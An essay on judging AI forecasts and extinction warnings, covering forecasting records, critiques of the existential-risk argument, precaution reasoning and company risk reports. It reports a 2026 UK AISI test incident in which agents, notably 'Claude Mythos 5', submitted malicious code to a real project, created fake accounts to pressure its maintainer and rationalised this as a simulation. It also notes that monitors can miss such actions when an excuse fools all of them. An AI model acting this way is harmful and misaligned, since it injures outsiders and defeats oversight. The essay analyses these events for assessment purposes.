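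Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason for the difference. They studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced or the number of people they employed. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision.

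The McKinsey figure counts companies that report any effect, so it would stay at 37% if AI doubled the profits of those companies and did nothing for the others. Competition can also lead companies to pass the savings on to customers. Still, an investor who took the growth in AI-written code as a forecast of profits would have expected the figure to rise.

### What the misses have in common

Recent forecasts of how AI would do on tests with a clear answer have mostly underestimated its progress. Forecasts that machines would take over a whole job have mostly set the date too early, as with Simon's machines, Musk's robotaxis and Hinton's advice about radiologists. This makes sense, because a machine that can do the central task still has to deal with roadworks, reviewers and regulators. The record suggests adjusting the two kinds of forecast in opposite directions, instead of discounting all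 predictions about AI by the same amount.

But different kinds of forecast tended to come from different kinds of forecaster. Most of the slow forecasts came from panels and outside academics, and several of the fast ones came from people selling the technology. Perhaps sellers are too optimistic about everything and outsiders too cautious. OpenAI's intern goal is a partial counterexample, because a seller set a date for a capability and at least arguably met it, though OpenAI itself judged whether it had.

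A bigger problem is that the nine predictions above were chosen for balance. Three expected progress too early and three expected it too late, so they can't show which error is more common. Panels avoid some of this problem by fixing their questions in advance, but the choice of questions can still skew the results. Many of the AI questions scored so far were about benchmarks, where progress has been unusually fast.

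*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody can build a track record on AGI itself, and proposes frequent forecasting contests about milestones 6 to 24 months away. Such a contest could also test whether the pattern depends more on who makes the forecast or on what is being forecast. Company executives and outside forecasters would both predict next year's best score on a new test and next year's share of firms reporting higher profits from AI. If both groups underestimated the score and overestimated the share of firms, the kind of forecast would matter more than who made it.

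## Should warnings about AI catastrophe be assessed as promises are?

A forecasting contest that covers the next two years can't test the warning that AI may one day kill everyone, and nobody would be alive to score the warning if it came true. Governments still have to decide how seriously to take it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

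Some critics regard these warnings as a form of promise. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product will be extraordinarily powerful. The warning brings publicity, and it suggests that the company's own experts should help write the rules. On this view, an assessor should treat the warning like the press release about the Philips blood test and find out who is speaking and what they want.

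### Truth, sincerity and rightness

Critics of the AI extinction warning, which they call the "existential threat argument", have examined it with three tests from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, people who speak to reach an understanding with others implicitly claim that their statement is true, sincere, and right by the norms that apply. A listener can reject the statement if it fails any of these tests. The critics concluded that the extinction warning fails all three.

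On whether the warnings are true, the critics argue that the idea of a machine more intelligent than people rests on a confusion. They think intelligence belongs to a living person among other people, and that nobody can explain it by describing what a brain is made of. A language model, in their view, only calculates which words are likely to occur together. But for a warning about losing control of AI to be true, a system would only have to plan, write code and persuade people well enough to get its way, and it could do that whether or not it understood anything. The critics also accept that people could cause a catastrophe by putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, which wouldn't require superintelligence.

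The critics have better evidence for doubting the sincerity of those who warn. Sam Altman warned of extinction while leading OpenAI, whose mission is to build AGI. The company also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. The critics acknowledge that they can't know anyone's private motives and that some of those who warn probably believe what they say.

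The lobbying also counts against part of their theory. If warnings only helped AI companies, the companies would have little reason to oppose the rules that follow from them. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

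On rightness, the critics connect the warning with longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. They object that longtermists neglect people whom AI already harms, many of them in poorer countries. That may be a good objection to longtermism, but people can care about extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone alive today, including the people the critics want to protect.

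### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at how researchers make such futures seem plausible. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found that many authors described AI as a rival to people, and that a considerable proportion connected loss of control with AI becoming conscious or sentient. Authors very often calculated probabilities and dates. One put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any such AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were "wishful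 worries" rather than plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise.

Leaving out these conditions is a serious weakness, because the prediction then can't be compared with what is happening now. Including them would not always lower the estimated risk of catastrophe, though. Rivalry between companies or countries, for example, could slow AI development by restricting the supply of chips, but it could also lead developers to skip safety tests.

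Bareis and colleagues are also right that a number can make a guess look scientific, even when the number is reassuring. By their account, one of the papers speculated that a certain type of AI could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. But replacing every number with the word "plausible" would make the claims harder to check, because nobody could later work out how wrong they were.

The choice of papers limits what the review can establish. The review states that its databases don't cover every publication or viewpoint. Many technical studies of how AI systems behave appear as preprints or as reports from companies and institutes, so a search of indexed journals will find more philosophy and fewer experiments. A weak argument in a journal also doesn't make its conclusion false, since somebody else may have a better argument for it.

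The review's account of political influence is less convincing. It lists the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but in 2023 he published an essay dismissing the idea that AI would kill humanity. Investors can have a financial interest in playing down the danger as well as exaggerating it.

### Why gloomy stories spread

In 2017 a pupil of about 16 told the Swiss researcher Marc Audétat that machines would soon do everything and that his schooling would be useless. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) argues that such stories reach so many people because attention is fixed while more and more things compete for it, so researchers and companies need striking stories to be noticed. Around the turn of the millennium, they promised to cure cancer and stop ageing. Audétat thinks these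 futures became too bright to be credible, and that stories of disruption then attracted more attention.

His main example concerns jobs rather than extinction. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. A headline in the *Huffington Post* turned this into "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". Changing "at risk" to "will be" is an example of Nordmann's if-and-then fallacy. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' more balanced predictions, in which new jobs made up for the lost ones, but the media hardly noticed. The OECD later estimated that 9% of American jobs were at risk.

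This comparison doesn't show that pessimism explains the difference in coverage. Audétat himself thinks the Pew report probably failed to spread because it had no striking figure. A fairer test would compare the coverage of optimistic and pessimistic studies that all had such a figure.

Even if gloomy stories spread more easily, some of them are true. An assessor who reads the same warning, or the same report of a miracle cure, in twenty newspapers should find out how many separate pieces of evidence the stories are based on, because there may be only one.

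### People who warn without selling AI

A company that makes smoke alarms profits when people worry about fire, but houses do burn down. The company's financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence about fires, though it doesn't show how common fires are.

Many of those who warn about AI also don't work for AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor. Scientists also gain fame and research funding from alarming predictions, but scholars who study hype benefit from hype too. If every such interest disqualified a speaker, hardly anyone would be left to discuss the subject.

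The case for acting before the evidence is complete depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Collingridge advised societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could still correct, and nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. If a $10 billion precaution lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $50 billion, so it is worth buying even if the disaster would probably never have happened. Gidney reasoned similarly when he recommended replacing RSA encryption before anyone could build a machine to break it.

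The danger of this reasoning is that if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any expense. The speaker should therefore have some reason to think that the probability is more than negligible and that the precaution would reduce it. Precautions can also do irreversible harm. If slower AI research delays a good drug by a year, some patients will die waiting for it.

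Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but remained just as concerned about present harms such as bias. In general, participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

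That is good evidence about public opinion, but governments have limited staff and money and may have to choose. In September 2023, for example, the British government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics while a new task force focused on the most advanced models. The task force later became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 AISI investigated something its own tests had done to real people, so an organisation set up largely because of future risks was dealing with a present one.

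### The British incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI had been testing several AI models' hacking abilities, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run one exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted against real people and organisations without permission. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs.

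The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The conditions were unusual. AISI told Cyber Daily that a configuration error had left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. It asked the public to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to The Record.

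An innocent explanation is that the model took the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work in up to 16 places, adding that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With more edits, the model agreed more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

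Mistaken identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had described an attack as harmful when asked.

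Nobody in the replays was real, so a model that suspected a simulation was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. They still recommend treating the attacks as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had used the simulation excuse in July, when it was false. That is sensible advice for a safety institute, but we still can't estimate from the replays how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

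### How far is this from catastrophe?

Nordmann gave global warming as his example of a warning worth discussing, because people can investigate the trend now. The AI warning partly meets this standard, because researchers can examine how models behave when a task conflicts with other people's interests. At least some of the models behaved badly, and critics who call the whole subject science fiction have to take account of these results.

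The incident is still far from extinction. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task people had given it, but used means they had not approved. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that the model had a lasting aim of its own or could have stopped staff from turning it off. In an earlier test, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage by any of four advanced models.

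Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other such incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. To find out how common such incidents are, the company then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed one of the four because it left out the relevant set.

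### Four claims inside one warning

Suppose somebody warns that AI will escape human control and kill everyone unless governments halt the training of more powerful models. The warning contains separate claims about capability, behaviour, safeguards and a remedy, and the evidence for each differs greatly.

The capability claim is that AI will be able to defeat a determined effort to stop it. Models have improved very quickly at mathematics and hacking, but nobody has shown one that could do that. The speaker can make the claim easier to check by naming an ability that would have to come first, such as running for a month on stolen computers without anyone noticing. Laboratories could test for this ability in isolation.

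The July incident is mainly evidence about behaviour. It supports the claim that capable agents sometimes act against outsiders to finish a job and then give bad reasons for doing so. To support the larger claim, researchers would need evidence that a model pursues a harmful aim across many tasks, including when people try to correct it.

The incident is weaker evidence for the claim about safeguards than it looks, because AISI had turned some of them off. A finding about one of Anthropic's own incidents is more worrying. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's system for reviewing a model's work afterwards would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasons made its actions look acceptable. Suppose three monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if the same excuse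 gets past all of them, they will miss the same one in ten, so the second and third monitors add no protection.

A remedy is also a promise, so an assessor can examine it with the method of Lucivero and colleagues. For a new monitoring program, the feasibility claim is that it detects dangerous actions. The usability claim is that companies will leave it on even when it slows their work, and the desirability claim is that it will make people safer without giving a company or government too much power to watch them. A halt to training raises similar questions, including whether other countries would observe it. Someone could accept the first three claims in the warning and still reject the halt.

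### Assessing reassurance the same way

Companies also have an interest in saying that their products are safe. An AI company can profit from both warnings and reassurance, since warnings suggest that its model is powerful, and customers want a model that is both powerful and safe. An assessor who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interest should discount reassurance for the same reason.

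Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. The company divided its case into claims that outsiders could examine separately. For instance, it argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed a severe and general misalignment. It also listed limitations, including the possibility that models recognised tests more often than it believed.

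METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but were much less persuaded by its argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

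Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. Anthropic's models are improving quickly, so a judgement that they are safe because of what they can't do could soon be out of date, even if nothing else changes.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR also depends on companies for access, and an organisation that assesses AI risk has some interest in people taking that risk seriously. These interests conflict, which is perhaps better than having only one of them, but readers still can't repeat the assessment.

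### What a six-week delay proves

People sometimes judge sincerity by what a speaker is willing to give up. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

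A costly action is evidence of belief if people without the belief would be less likely to take it. Suppose a company that believed its own warnings would delay training half the time, and one that didn't would do so one time in five. An observer who had thought belief and disbelief equally likely should, after seeing a delay, put the chance that the company believes its warnings at about 71%. But a delay also brings favourable publicity, and better security is useful to a company with valuable software to protect. The more a company benefits from these actions, the weaker they are as evidence of what its leaders believe.

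In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay. This is likely partly because research continues during the delay and competitors don't have to wait for Anthropic.

This small effect is a reason to doubt the delay as a remedy, but it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because a company can make a real sacrifice for something that hardly helps. Even perfect sincerity wouldn't show that the danger is real, since people can make great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Outsiders would learn more from a company that named in advance a test result at which it would stop training, let someone else run the test, and then stopped when the test gave that result.
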